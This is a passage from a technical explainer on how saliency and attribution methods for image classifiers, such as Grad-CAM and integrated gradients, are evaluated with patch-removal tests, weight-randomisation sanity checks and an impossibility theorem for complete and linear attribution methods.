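The best method varies by network. Hesse and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and a close relative tended to do best on networks where attribution methods generally score well, while integrated gradients with a random baseline tended to do best on networks where they score lower. Attribution scores were higher on VGG16 than on ResNet-50, and fell as ResNets became deeper or wider. They suggest that explaining the last layer is enough for a simple network, but that a complicated one has to be explained as a whole.

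None of the general-purpose methods scored well in absolute terms. BagNet-33, a network that processes small patches separately and combines the results, scored 0.797 with its built-in explanation, but it was less accurate, at 68 percent on ImageNet.

Taking absolute values halved the score of integrated gradients with a random baseline. A likely reason is that positive and negative noise can cancel when the scores of the more than 3,000 pixels in each patch are summed, but only if the scores keep their signs. Blurring also helped noise cancel in the grid experiments of Rao and colleagues. Because the test scores whole patches, it can't show whether the finer detail in an integrated-gradients map is correct. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to separate them well.

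### Why masks can give a different order

On pet photographs, also with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM matched the animals' outlines better than integrated gradients did. That result is compatible with the one from Hesse and colleagues. In the four-patch example, map C puts 90 percent of its attribution on the car, so it would match the car's outline better than map D. But map D ranks the patches better, because the network relied on the road more than on the door. Grad-CAM tends to spread over an object, which improves its match with the outline even where the network ignored part of the object.

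Deleting one patch at a time can also miss features the classifier uses. In the classifier with the wheel and the roof, removing either one leaves the score at 0.9 because the other is enough to keep it there. The single-deletion test would rate both as unimportant as the sky and rank the road first. Hesse and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that any explanation simplifies the network and that no single level of simplification is correct.

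### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomisation tests in 2018. One replaces a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compares the map at each stage with the original map. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those from a network trained on the real labels. A map that stays the same in either test can't explain what the network learned.

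Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it passes gradients back through ReLU units, failed because its maps hardly changed.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison kept the signs, as in the junco photograph described earlier. The rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero when signs were kept, but the maps stayed similar when only absolute values were compared. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized, and stayed there.

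Even for Grad-CAM, passing the test depended on how similarity was measured. Adebayo and colleagues also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images. By SSIM, the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps for the Inception network stayed among the most similar to the originals.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that SSIM rewards noise. For patches from two maps $A$ and $B$, one factor in the index is

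$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + c}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + c}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $c$ is a constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor small. A method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers every time would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so a good score for a gradient method may partly reflect its speckle.

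Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the top of a network should not completely change a correct map. The lower layers stay intact, and if they don't respond to a smooth lake surface, no later layer can use it. In ResNets, shortcuts carry information around the randomised layers, so the logits can stay similar.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. If one of two equally large groups of units has activations five times as high as the other's and a positive total contribution, the weaker group's total has about a 6 percent chance of exceeding it, according to Binder and colleagues' theorem.

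A removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs gave them further reason for doubt. They replaced the 30 patches that each method ranked highest with blurred copies, one by one. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation found patches that mattered more to the output than those found by integrated gradients or plain gradients. Guided Backpropagation did better than these two methods even though it had failed the randomisation test most clearly and they had passed it.

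Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation can support a yes-or-no judgement about whether a map depends on the weights, but can't rank the methods that pass. Later work has mostly kept the test but changed how it compares maps. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and instead uses the rank correlation of absolute scores and a measure of how similar the edge directions are.

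*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which deals with aerial and satellite images, uses a version that doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. If $\xi$ is a map's complexity, calculated from a histogram of its scores, the result is

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network}) - \xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}$$

This avoids SSIM's problem with unrelated noise but ignores position, so a map that moved from a bird to the sky without changing its values would count as unchanged. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists further variants, including randomisation from the bottom layer upwards. Binder and colleagues considered that order more promising because it disrupts the strong activations that otherwise survive.

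### Several scores for the same maps

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran localisation, removal and randomisation tests on the same layer-map methods. The table shows results for brain scans. The last column is the rank correlation between each method's maps before and after randomising only the final classifier, so a low value means the map depends on the classifier. Eigen-CAM shows the strongest pattern in a layer's activations, regardless of the class.

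| Method | Hottest point in tumour | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation after randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 43.3% | 0.510 | 0.847 | 0.280 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 25.8% | 0.453 | 0.845 | 0.307 |
| LayerCAM | 30.7% | 0.492 | 0.806 | 0.920 |
| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 0.442 | 0.840 | 0.265 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 0.465 | 0.823 | 0.330 |
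| Eigen-CAM | 12.2% | 0.556 | 0.706 | 1.000 |

LayerCAM hit the tumour more often than any other existing method in the study, but its maps barely changed when the network could no longer classify anything, so its hits are weak evidence that it shows what the classifier used. HiResCAM hit the tumour less often, but it had the best deletion score, and its maps depended far more on the classifier.

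On everyday photographs, HiResCAM had the best deletion and insertion scores, although the difference in insertion was not statistically significant. The two-layer map's hottest point fell on the object more often than HiResCAM's, at 94.7 percent compared with 91.4. When the researchers randomised more layers, the results varied more between random draws than between most gradient methods, which supports Binder and colleagues' advice against using randomisation to rank these methods.

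The study left out integrated gradients, but it shows that better localisation does not always bring better removal scores. The tuned maps in *Playing the Network Backward* and the regularised tumour maps of Akter and colleagues showed the same thing. Elangovan and Ting describe a larger benchmark, LATEC, which combined 17 attribution methods with 20 evaluation measures in 7,560 settings and found that the rankings were unreliable because the measures conflicted.

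### A limit on complete and linear methods

Better tests can't remove every uncertainty about integrated gradients, because the scores themselves leave some questions open. Suppose an output depends on one pixel, whose value is 1 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Two possible networks are

$$f(x) = 0.5x, \qquad g(x) = \min(2x,\; 1.5 - x)$$

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the photograph, so completeness requires a score of 0.5 for both. Brightening the pixel slightly would raise $f$ and lower $g$, but someone who sees only the score can't tell which network produced it.

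This is a case of the impossibility theorem described earlier. Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem by treating the use of an attribution score as a statistical test. A user looks at the score and decides between two descriptions of the network, such as "the output rises with this pixel" and "the output falls". Let sensitivity be the guaranteed probability of recognising a falling output and specificity the guaranteed probability of recognising a rising one. For any method that is complete and linear,

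$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule is guaranteed to identify a falling output at least 80 percent of the time, it can be guaranteed to identify a rising one at most 20 percent of the time, which is no better than randomly guessing "falling" 80 percent of the time.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, a pixel's score depends only on its own function.
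- The pixel can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user asks about.
- The network could be any member of a flexible family, one that can combine the behaviour in question near the photograph with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
- The user has no information except the attribution scores.

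The theorem concerns the worst case, but the single-pixel experiments described earlier gave little evidence that the scores are more informative on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved an average-case result for the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. Under their conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these functions.

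The theorem doesn't cover replacing a pixel with its baseline value, because it requires the baseline to lie outside the range of changes. Deleting a patch is similar to such a replacement, and there the scores did carry some information, as the correlations of about 0.2 from Hesse and colleagues show. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, such as the last stage of a ResNet, where integrated gradients can give each position's exact contribution, though the pixels behind those positions remain uncertain.

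The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which isn't complete, but Grad-CAM has no guarantee of its own. The theorem does apply to pictures of internal units made with integrated gradients, because a unit's activation is also the output of a flexible network. Plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes, but not necessarily for large ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how well their alternative, repeated runs on altered inputs, would work. Assume that changing a pixel by some amount can never change the output by more than $L$ times that amount. To detect whether a pixel can shift the output by at least $\varepsilon$ when it varies by up to $\delta$, $n$ random trials succeed with a probability of at least

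$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs are enough for a probability above 90 percent. For ten pixels varied together, such as a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at about 20,000. The cost grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so an analyst who wants to test a car's wheel this way has to alter it as a single feature.
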